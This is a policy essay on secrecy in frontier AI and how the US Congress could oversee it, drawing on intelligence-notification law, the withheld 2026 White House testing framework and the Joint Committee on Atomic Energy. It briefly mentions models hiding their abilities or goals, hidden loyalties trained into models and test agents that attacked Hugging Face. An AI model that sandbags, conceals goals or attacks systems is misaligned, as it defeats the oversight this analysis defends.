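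OpenAI replies that it has accepted real constraints. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that many of its critics' legal arguments would fail "under a fair account of the facts". When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance, which it credited the attorneys general with improving. The company also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, although thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they get less access than Altman had promised.

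The attorneys general remain the only outsiders with formal power over the arrangement. California's attorney general can ask a San Francisco court to settle disputes about the memorandum, and OpenAI's senior managers must be available to his office every quarter. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. On November 16, 2026, the attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The suit could force OpenAI to produce records that its committee has kept confidential, though it will not stop next month's release. Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders need some of those records to do so.

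## Deciding what stays secret and who must be told

OpenAI's safety committee keeps its decisions confidential, and since August 2026 the White House has withheld the rules federal agencies use to test new models. Some secrecy is needed, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it. But a government can share secrets with its legislature while keeping them from thieves, and much of what companies and officials withhold would be of little use to a thief.

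### Six things that might be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a thief could strip out the safeguards and nobody could recover the copy. Secrecy here does little harm to oversight, because examiners learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. They need to run the model, which they can do on the company's own computers. Supporters of open models answer that publishing weights lets any researcher study how a model works and stops a few firms from monopolising the technology. That is a good argument for publishing the weights of models well behind the frontier, whose dangers people already know.

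It is harder to decide whether research methods should stay secret. If a company finds a way to train a model with half the computing power, a rival that learns the method has in effect doubled its supply of chips. But outsiders can't check a method they have never seen, and some methods might make a model better at hiding its goals. Companies have much less reason to keep safety techniques secret, because secrecy leaves rivals' models more dangerous than they need to be.

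Publishing a model's capability level may spur rivals to go faster and give criminals ideas. Hiding it leaves hospitals and banks unable to prepare, and makes it easier to exaggerate how far ahead a competitor is. The amount of detail published also matters. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities warns defenders without giving attackers a method, but the test files behind it might also show attackers what to do.

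A company may keep an incident secret because a report can expose a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or because it expects a lawsuit and prefers not to put the incident in writing. The first reason weakens once the company has fixed the flaw, while other companies can still make the same mistake. Aviation has partly addressed the second. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers, removed the names, and published the lessons.

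Governments have a reason to hide their thresholds, the test results at which a model comes under special rules. A developer who knows the exact test can train a model to score just below the threshold. But if the threshold is secret, developers can't plan for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to favoured and unpopular companies. Officials could publish the threshold and the procedure and keep only the test questions secret, as schools do with exams.

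The existence of a system is the most damaging thing to hide, because people who have never heard of it can't ask about the other five. A government may have a good reason to hide a new cyber weapon from an enemy, but somebody outside the chain of command still has to know it exists, or the person at the top can use it without any check.

### The law on secret government programmes

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning.

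Stricter rules apply to covert action, which means influencing political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can approve it orally, but someone must record the decision at once, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise an action that has already happened or one that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

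The president normally reports a finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital interests, he may tell only the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If he tells nobody beforehand, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Under changes Congress made in 2010, the other committee members must at least get a general description of any finding limited to the eight. After 180 days, he must either give them access to the finding or explain in writing why access is still limited.

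The Defense Department must notify the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme, its most restricted kind. For the most sensitive of these programmes, the secretary can limit the details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all.

None of these laws was written with frontier AI in mind, and how they apply depends on who uses the system and for what. If the CIA secretly used one to sabotage a foreign data centre, the president would need a finding. If the military did the same thing, it probably wouldn't count as covert action, because in 2018 Congress classed most secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity. The armed services committees would instead get written notice within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. An AI company that kept its best model secret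 from Congress would break none of these laws, because they bind only the government.

### Four secret programmes and when Congress learned of them

| Programme | Start | First members told | Rest of Congress learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | February 1944 | August 1945 |
| Arms sales to Iran | January 1986 (main finding) | November 1986 | November 1986 |
| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | October 2001 | December 2005 |
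| CIA interrogation | August 2002 (harsh methods) | September 2002 | September 2006, after partial leaks |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came before any of these laws. It cost about $2 billion, which the War Department hid in the army's budget. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and that June they told four senators. All seven helped pass the funds without debate. Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating war spending, had asked about the project in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He got his first full briefing in April 1945, as president, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

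Congress kept that secret well, but Soviet spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the bomb's design. Stalin knew more about the bomb than nearly every member of Congress. An AI company whose staff can access the model weights is also vulnerable to spies on the inside, and telling fewer legislators does nothing to fix that. After the war, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave it a legal right to information.

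On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorised arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Not even the Gang of Eight was told. A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings on November 3. Justice Department lawyers then concluded that the legal requirement to give "timely" notice left the president almost complete freedom to choose when to give it. An earlier finding was meant to approve a shipment that had already taken place, and Reagan's national security adviser later tore it up. Because of these events, the law now requires written findings and forbids retroactive ones, but Congress did not set a number of days for "timely" notice.

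After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency collect some Americans' communications without warrants. Officials briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees within weeks, but nearly everyone else in Congress learned of the programme from the *New York Times* four years later. The Congressional Research Service questioned the legality of the narrow briefings in January 2006, because the Gang of Eight exception allows them for covert action and the programme looked like ordinary intelligence collection.

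The CIA first told leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The committee's 2014 study found that the CIA did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

### What a member who knows can do

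Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a surveillance briefing in July 2003. He wrote to Vice President Cheney the same day, by hand because he couldn't share the contents with a typist. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff or counsel he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope as proof that he had objected, but the programme continued.

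A member in his position can question the officials, write a letter, or ask the president to tell more people. He can try to cut the programme's funding, but he needs votes from colleagues who don't know what they are voting on. The Constitution protects him from prosecution for what he says on the floor of his chamber, though the chamber can still punish him. He may also struggle to prove what officials told him. In 2009, the CIA listed four dates on which it said it had briefed Senator Bob Graham about interrogation. Graham, who kept daily notebooks, showed that three of the briefings had never happened.

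AI would make Rockefeller's difficulty worse. Few senators could examine a model's tests themselves to judge whether it might be hiding its abilities, so they would need someone to do it for them. Allowing each member of the Gang of Eight one cleared technical adviser would let eight more people into the secret and probably do more good than telling another twenty politicians.

Notifying only a few legislators has sometimes worked. *Time* reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, objected strongly when she learned of a CIA plan to influence Iraq's coming election, and the administration backed away from it. The plan was easy to understand without an adviser, and officials told her before it had gone far.

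Defenders of narrow notice argue that each extra person told could leak the secret. Before 1980 the president had to report covert actions to as many as eight committees, and Congress itself agreed to cut the number to two. In the winter of 1979–80, President Carter waited until six American diplomats were safely out of Tehran before telling Congress about the operation to rescue them with Canada's help, and a leak might have gotten them killed. Members of Congress do sometimes leak information. Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the intelligence committee in 1987 after he let a reporter see a draft report on the Iran affair.

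But the leaks that ended the programmes in the table don't support the restrictions very well. A Lebanese magazine broke the Iran story, and a Justice Department lawyer later identified himself as a source for the surveillance story. Nobody can count the leaks that narrow notice prevented, so the argument that it protects secrets may be partly right. That argument is most convincing for an operation like the one in Tehran, which ended within three months and left nothing to hide afterwards. A frontier AI system stays in use and keeps changing. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it almost triples in the 180 days that a president can restrict a finding to eight people without giving new reasons.

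### The testing order of June 2026

President Trump's June order on AI, Executive Order 14409, makes one part of the government's testing secret and leaves the rest open. The order, published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

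Separately, the order calls for a framework of rules for the voluntary review, which can last up to 30 days. The government's access to a model is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the model and the company's trade secrets. The order does not classify the framework, so withholding it was the White House's choice. But the order also does not require anyone to publish the framework or show it to Congress.

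On August 3, officials said the agencies had met their 60-day deadline, but they would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Companies that weren't invited were not told what it contained, and the White House did not plan to publish it, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

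Reporters had an outline within hours. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It would keep models under review in high-security environments, limit employees' access to them, and require detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. These officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

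The framework excludes open models. This may be reasonable, since the government would find it hard to control files that anyone can copy. But it means open models skip review before release, even though they are the models for which a later review can do least. The decision deserved a public argument, but the public learned of it from anonymous sources.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials at the meeting didn't let companies scan or photograph the document, so people who have to follow the rules are largely relying on memory. According to one source, the government defined a covered model by telling companies, in effect, that they know a new frontier model when they make one. The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on real incidents that their models cause before release. That gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were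 in an internal test at the time.

Because of this secrecy, a company lawyer can read the framework's general outline in the press but not its exact wording. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they know so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

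### The administration's reasons

The White House has given no public reason for withholding the framework. It did not answer Semafor's question about this, and in September it did not respond to repeated requests from CBS News for the article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The closest thing to an explanation came from an official who told Axios that the White House was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

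Trump did explain why the review is so light. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that in May he postponed an earlier draft, which would have given the government 90 days with each model, because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it could hurt American companies competing with China. That is a reason to shorten the review but not to hide its rules, and companies could arguably comply faster if they had a copy.

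Some secrecy is easier to justify. Details of where the government stores unreleased models would help a spy, and an exact description of the tests would help a developer game them. The advocates who wrote to Trump on September 9 accepted that he might need to withhold some portions. In their letter, which ARI published, they asked for the standards, requirements and structure, and for policymakers to have full access. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, as well as Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agrees with them on regulation.

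The results of the reviews are secret, as are the rules. CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through the process because Sam Altman chose to mention it, calling it "productive". A company that had a worse experience could choose not to mention its review. In August, members of Congress began asking why the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

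### Whether Congress has seen the framework

There is no public sign that Congress had received the framework by early October. The clearest evidence is a letter that Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators sent to six senior officials on August 4, the day officials showed the framework to companies. The senators asked what standards the government used, who applied them and under what legal authority. As vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, Warner belongs to the Gang of Eight, the smallest group that the law recognises. If the president had told even that group, Warner would have known some of the answers, though he may still have wanted them in a form he could repeat.

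Sen. Mark Warner had welcomed the order in June. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he strongly supported having the NSA lead the evaluations and noted that his committee had included this in three annual intelligence bills. But he promised to watch for officials using the tests to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan ends.

In August, after the 18-day halt to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sen. Mark Warner and colleagues wrote to the Trump administration (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators allowed that officials might have had real security concerns, but objected that the standards were opaque and unpredictable. They argued that when the executive uses powers Congress has delegated, such as export controls, it must "keep Congress fully apprised". They also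 asked how officials record the changes they informally request from companies, including when a company fears export controls if it refuses. Requests made by phone may leave no document for a court or committee to review.

The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format makes sense for most AI secrets because the rules can go in the letter and the test questions in the annex. But a request from five members of the minority party has no legal force. In October, two Democratic senators were still writing to officials, this time about industry's influence on the unreleased framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Their party won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so its members will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

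Warner could also argue that the law already entitles him to an answer. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and if its testing counts as an intelligence activity, the president must keep both intelligence committees fully informed. The Gang of Eight exception wouldn't apply, because testing an American company's model with its consent isn't covert action. The president's lawyers might reply that the testing is cybersecurity work, not intelligence. No court is likely to settle the question soon, so Congress would do better to write the duty to report this testing into a statute.

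Two bills would partly address this. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make testing of the most advanced models mandatory and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants the work done in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

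### Publishing everything but the weights

The AI Futures Project went much further in 2026 and proposed that AI companies publish everything except the weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had argued in a 2025 essay that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A secret project leaves the hardest safety problems to a few insiders, many of whom have a stake in going ahead. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, outsiders helped expose Agent-4. Secrecy also gives insiders knowledge they could use to take power.

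Publication would also weaken two of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. A company that shares its methods will find it hard to build a commanding lead, and an executive can't easily train a hidden loyalty into a model when thousands of strangers are reading how it is trained. The executive could still lie about what the company was doing, so someone would have to check the published record against what the company's computers were running.

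The obvious objection to publishing these methods is that a foreign government would no longer have to steal them, and with enough chips it could train a similar model itself. How much of a lead publication gives up depends on how well companies keep their secrets today. Publishing a method that a rival would steal or rediscover within six months anyway gives up a six-month lead, compared with three years for a method the company could have protected that long. Gladstone AI's warning about Chinese spies suggests that the shorter figure may be closer for now, in which case secrecy hides these methods from American voters better than from the Chinese government. Better security would strengthen the case against publishing, while limits on a rival's supply of chips would weaken it.

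Misuse is the more difficult objection, because criminals and terrorists mostly lack the skill to steal from a frontier company. Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. Publishing in full how the company tests for such dangers, or the prompts that get past its safeguards, would help people like that. An attacker wouldn't need leaked weights, since they could use the company's own service.

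Companies would lose money as well. They pay for training partly because they expect to know something their rivals don't, and they would invest less if every discovery became public immediately. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may count the lower investment as a benefit.

A narrower rule could keep much of the proposal's benefit. Companies would announce immediately that a new model exists, roughly what it can do and what instructions it follows. They would report incidents as soon as they had fixed the flaw. They would show their training methods to outside examiners immediately and publish them perhaps a year later. Test questions, working attacks and biological details would stay secret. Outsiders would know enough to ask good questions, but they would depend on the examiners for some of the answers.

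### Employees who report what they know

Disclosure rules rely on someone noticing when a company breaks them, and that person usually works there. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left, though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it.

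Older American laws protect employees who report fraud to financial regulators, and many states protect those who report crimes. These laws offer little protection to employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, which includes much of frontier AI development.

SB 53 partly fills this gap in California. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The whistleblower protection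 doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety team who finds the same danger, or anyone who goes straight to a newspaper.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about AI security flaws or serious dangers, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to take these rights away.

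Classified information makes reporting harder still. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019, an official's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine took 44 days to reach Congress because the acting director of national intelligence held it back. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told the committees it existed.

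A worker at an AI company that joins the voluntary testing may fall outside all of these protections. Suppose she learns that her company's model crossed the classified threshold and that officials allowed its release as a favour. She can't tell the press without risking prosecution. She might not count as an intelligence contractor, because her company volunteered the model rather than supplying it under contract. SB 53 would protect a report to a federal authority only if her job and the danger fit its definitions, and that authority might be the one that granted the favour. Congress could close this gap by giving anyone who works on government testing of AI, in or out of government, the right to take classified concerns directly to the intelligence committees.

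Some employees speak up without any such right. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed with him, CBS News reported. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. They could do this fairly safely because they were giving opinions, not disclosing secrets. An employee who disclosed what she knew about a particular model would take a much greater risk, but her information would be more useful to Congress than additional signatures.

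## Building oversight by a legislature

An employee's warning does little good if the legislators who receive it can't check or act on it. To oversee a frontier AI system, a legislature needs a legal right to information, the power to compel evidence and impose sanctions, members who are allowed to see secrets, technical staff, and one committee with clear jurisdiction. The US Congress has only some of these.

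| Requirement | What happens without it | What Congress had for frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Members learn what someone chooses to tell them | Notice of intelligence activities; nothing from companies |
| Power to compel evidence | A company can ignore a question | Subpoenas |
| Members who may see secrets | Officials refuse to answer on security grounds | Access for members, with limits on the most sensitive programmes |
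| Technical staff | Nobody can tell whether an answer is true | A few specialists and a team at its audit agency |
| One committee with clear jurisdiction | Each committee sees part of the problem | Many committees with overlapping claims |
| Sanction | The controller ignores the findings | Budgets, confirmations and new laws |

A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, is a poor substitute for a duty to inform the legislature, because a committee has to know what to ask for. A duty to inform also covers things the committee has never heard of. Democratic leaders of House committees have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. The companies can refuse without breaking any law.

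Subpoenas work better against companies than against the president. If a company defies a Senate subpoena, the Senate can ask a federal court to order it to comply, but the law that allows this does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity. Either chamber can also accuse a witness of criminal contempt, but the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. A Senate committee could therefore get OpenAI's test records more easily than the White House's testing framework.

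Members of Congress need no security clearance, because their office entitles them to see classified information. Their aides do need one, and executive agencies carry out the background checks. An expert who is still waiting for a clearance can't help a senator in a closed briefing.

Sanctions are the weakest part of legislative oversight. Congress can cut an agency's budget or refuse to confirm its head, but an AI company doesn't depend on Congress for funding. Congress could bar federal agencies from buying models from any company that hides incidents, but that would take a law, which the president can veto.

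### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once built nearly all of this for atomic energy. After the Second World War, legislators argued over whether soldiers or civilians should run it, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to civilians. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. On January 1, 1947, the commission took over the army's atomic laboratories and bomb factories and gained a legal monopoly on the fissionable material needed for bombs.

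The same act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to watch the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Congress later reused that phrase in its intelligence laws. In 1954, Congress placed a similar duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work. The committee could issue subpoenas, hire its own experts and borrow staff from government agencies.

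Its power over legislation was even more unusual, and no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had it. Normally, separate committees in the House and Senate write different versions of a bill and negotiate afterwards. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to this one committee, which could send the same text to both chambers. From 1954 the commission also needed a law written by the committee before it could spend money on new plants, and from 1963 this applied to all its spending. The appropriations committees still had to provide the money.

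A legal right to information does not ensure that legislators will use it. In its first years the committee chose not to learn how many bombs the country had, partly because its members feared the responsibility of knowing. By 1949 its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, was complaining that it did not know the number.

### What the committee achieved

The committee's best work on control came in late 1960, when members visited American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe. They found allied aircraft on alert, already loaded with American bombs. Some were guarded by a single American sentry, so anyone who got past that sentry would have controlled the bomb. The committee pressed President Kennedy to fit the weapons with electronic locks, and in 1962 he ordered them for nuclear weapons in Europe. The visitors included Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who understood the problem and could help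 find a technical solution. Without him, the politicians might have recommended only more guards.

The committee also exposed a safety dispute that the commission wanted to keep private. In 1956, a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers doubted that the evidence showed it could run there without danger to the public. The commission approved construction anyway and would not publish the advisers' report, but a dissenting commissioner had told the committee about it. The commission offered the committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, a copy if he kept it confidential. He refused and alerted Michigan's governor. In 1957, Congress made the commission publish such reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though without a serious release of radiation.

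In 1959 President Eisenhower nominated Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the commission during this dispute, as commerce secretary. Anderson led the opposition, accusing Strauss of withholding information from Congress, and the Senate rejected the nomination by 49 votes to 46. The Senate could punish Strauss for his secrecy only because he wanted another job that needed its approval, and the chief executive of an AI company may never want such a job.

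Secrecy was sometimes a problem on the committee's side too. In January 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb's design on an overnight train. The committee's staff had written them for a history of the bomb programme and wanted him to check them. Anyone who gives legislators their own technical staff has to accept some risk of such losses, and should pay for secure rooms where the staff can read documents without taking them away.

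### How the overseer became a promoter

Critics accused the committee of becoming the atomic industry's chief supporter in Congress, and there is plenty of evidence for this in its record. In 1949, the commission's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but McMahon lobbied President Truman to build it, and Truman sided with him. The 1957 law that opened reactor safety reports to the public also capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident, with the government paying most of it.

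The committee's membership helps explain this, because it attracted members from states with laboratories or bomb factories, such as New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington, who had good reason to want the programme to grow. The commission was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Because the committee had exclusive control of bills and far better access to secrets than anyone else in Congress, few outsiders could challenge what it said about reactor safety.

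In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety, and a separate agency for research and development. Several of the most powerful members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had retired by the end of 1976. The House took away the committee's power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished the committee later that year and divided its work among other committees.

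The committee's monopoly made it expert and fast, but also let it protect a technology it liked. An AI committee could easily become just as protective of AI, since members from states with AI companies or large data centres would probably compete for seats. Limits on how long members may serve would help, as would a rule that cleared staff from other committees can read its files. The committee should also leave AI subsidies and data-centre projects to others.

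A more basic limit of the atomic precedent is that the joint committee oversaw a government monopoly, which depended on Congress for all its funding. Congress could easily give a similar committee the same right to information about the Commerce Department's testing centre or the NSA's secret benchmarking. But AI companies are private, so Congress would first have to pass a law requiring them to report to someone.

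### A select committee, with or without power over bills

A select committee is one that a chamber sets up for a particular subject. On September 9, 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to create one on AI, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same on September 24. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wants the committee to hold hearings, coordinate the Senate's work on AI and recommend policy. He argues that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", since it touches subjects from biotechnology to financial markets. He also wants the committee to bring in technical expertise, according to MeriTalk. His letter did not specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction.

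Luján promised that the committee would "complement, not displace" existing ones. This makes it easier for their chairs to accept, but it also suggests a committee that cannot write bills. Among the Senate's select and special committees, the intelligence committee can write bills and authorise budgets, while the Special Committee on Aging can only study issues and hold hearings. An AI committee like the one on ageing could question a company's executives at a hearing, but it would then have to persuade the Commerce Committee, or some other committee, to act on its findings.

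Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to consolidate discussion of AI, and made it part of the Democrats' leadership race in November. He asked both candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day one plan" on AI. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Van Hollen supported the idea of a committee. Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, both in line to chair committees, were more guarded. Wyden wanted "to see the specifics", and Sanders did not immediately endorse the proposal. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

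Cruz has an obvious interest in keeping his committee's power, but his objection has some merit. Existing committees employ people who know banking, energy or defence, and a new one could take a year to hire people who know less. The Senate faced similar resistance when it created its intelligence committee in 1976, and responded partly by reserving eight seats for members of the four committees that would lose some of their work. An AI committee could likewise reserve seats for members of the Commerce, Intelligence, Armed Services and Homeland Security committees.

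NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reports that Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1. His spokeswoman had said he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, who have the most to lose from a new committee. Van Hollen's defeat therefore probably hurts the proposal, though he had predicted little disagreement with Schumer over the first hundred days. According to AP, senators had still not decided by December 4 whether to create the committee.

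The president cannot veto a Senate committee, because the Senate creates it by resolution. Opponents could still filibuster the resolution, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, according to The Arab American News' *Michigan Dems back Van Hollen as Schumer retains Senate leadership* (2026), so they would need four Republicans. The House has no filibuster, so Democrats there, with at least 259 seats, could create their own select committee in a day. They were considering one before the elections, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

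### A joint committee of both chambers

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents a committee of both chambers as the best chance of acting on the danger from automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. Van Hollen also spoke of a "joint committee" when he backed Hickenlooper's idea. With a joint committee, companies and officials would not have to give the same secret briefing twice, and both chambers could share one technical staff.

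A joint committee's power depends on the resolution or law that creates it. Congress's four permanent joint committees cannot send bills to either chamber, but the 2011 Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction had much more power. Congress gave its 12 members, six from each party, about three and a half months to write a plan, and promised a vote in both chambers without amendments or a filibuster. The plan needed seven votes to go forward, but the members never agreed on one. Fast procedures can help pass a bill only after members agree on it.

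Any AI committee will also have to decide how much of its work to do in public. In 2023, Schumer organised nine closed forums at which senators heard from technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they mattered. That is hard to prove, since party disagreement and industry opposition could have defeated the bills anyway. But the forums dealt largely with policy, which didn't need to be secret. In 1957 the atomic committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout, a subject much closer to weapons secrets, and the hearings helped start a national argument about nuclear testing.

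### Commissions that study and recommend

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, calls on Congress to first set up a temporary commission. It would have six months to produce an initial report. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would advise on what government should do, what AI developers and users should be responsible for, how everyone should share information, and which international agreements to seek. Baird also wants Congress to require safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies immediately, without waiting for the report.

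The commission could recommend laws but not make them. Giving developers seats on it would let them shape the rules that apply to them, but their knowledge is hard to replace. A reasonable compromise would be for the commission to hear all their evidence but not give them a vote.

Baird's best example is a private task force convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she then led. Within six months it had detailed how intelligence agencies should share information to prevent terrorism, and agencies began to follow its advice before the 9/11 Commission had finished. But the task force was advising an administration that already wanted to prevent another attack, whereas a commission on AI would be advising a president who sees most regulation as helping China.

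Congress can take years to act on good advice from a commission. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended much higher research spending in its 2021 final report. In 2024, the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was still urging Congress to reach the commission's figure of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI. House Democrats started their own AI commission in December 2025 and promised to develop expertise throughout 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). This commission belongs to one party and cannot compel evidence.

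A separate bill from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would create a commission on AI and the workforce. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports that ten members of Congress would sit on the commission and choose outside experts to join them. It would have seven months to issue a first report and 13 to issue its final recommendations. Google, IBM and several universities support the bill, which will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3.

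### Giving Congress its own experts

Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the systems, as quoted in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. He concluded that regulation must be a partnership with the companies. He is right about the gap in knowledge, but it is a stronger argument for Congress to hire experts, because legislators who depend on companies to explain the dangers cannot tell when the companies are wrong.

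From 1974 to 1995, Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the office so that legislators have a good source of information besides the industry. Moran notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 for the 535 members.

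A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised the office. Republicans closed it when they cut Congress's budget after winning the 1994 elections. Some still resented its doubts about Reagan's missile defence plans, and others thought it duplicated work done elsewhere. The complaint about duplication is stronger now, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up a technology assessment team in 2019. The old office's reports also often took more than a year, a pace that suited topics like acid rain better than it would suit AI.

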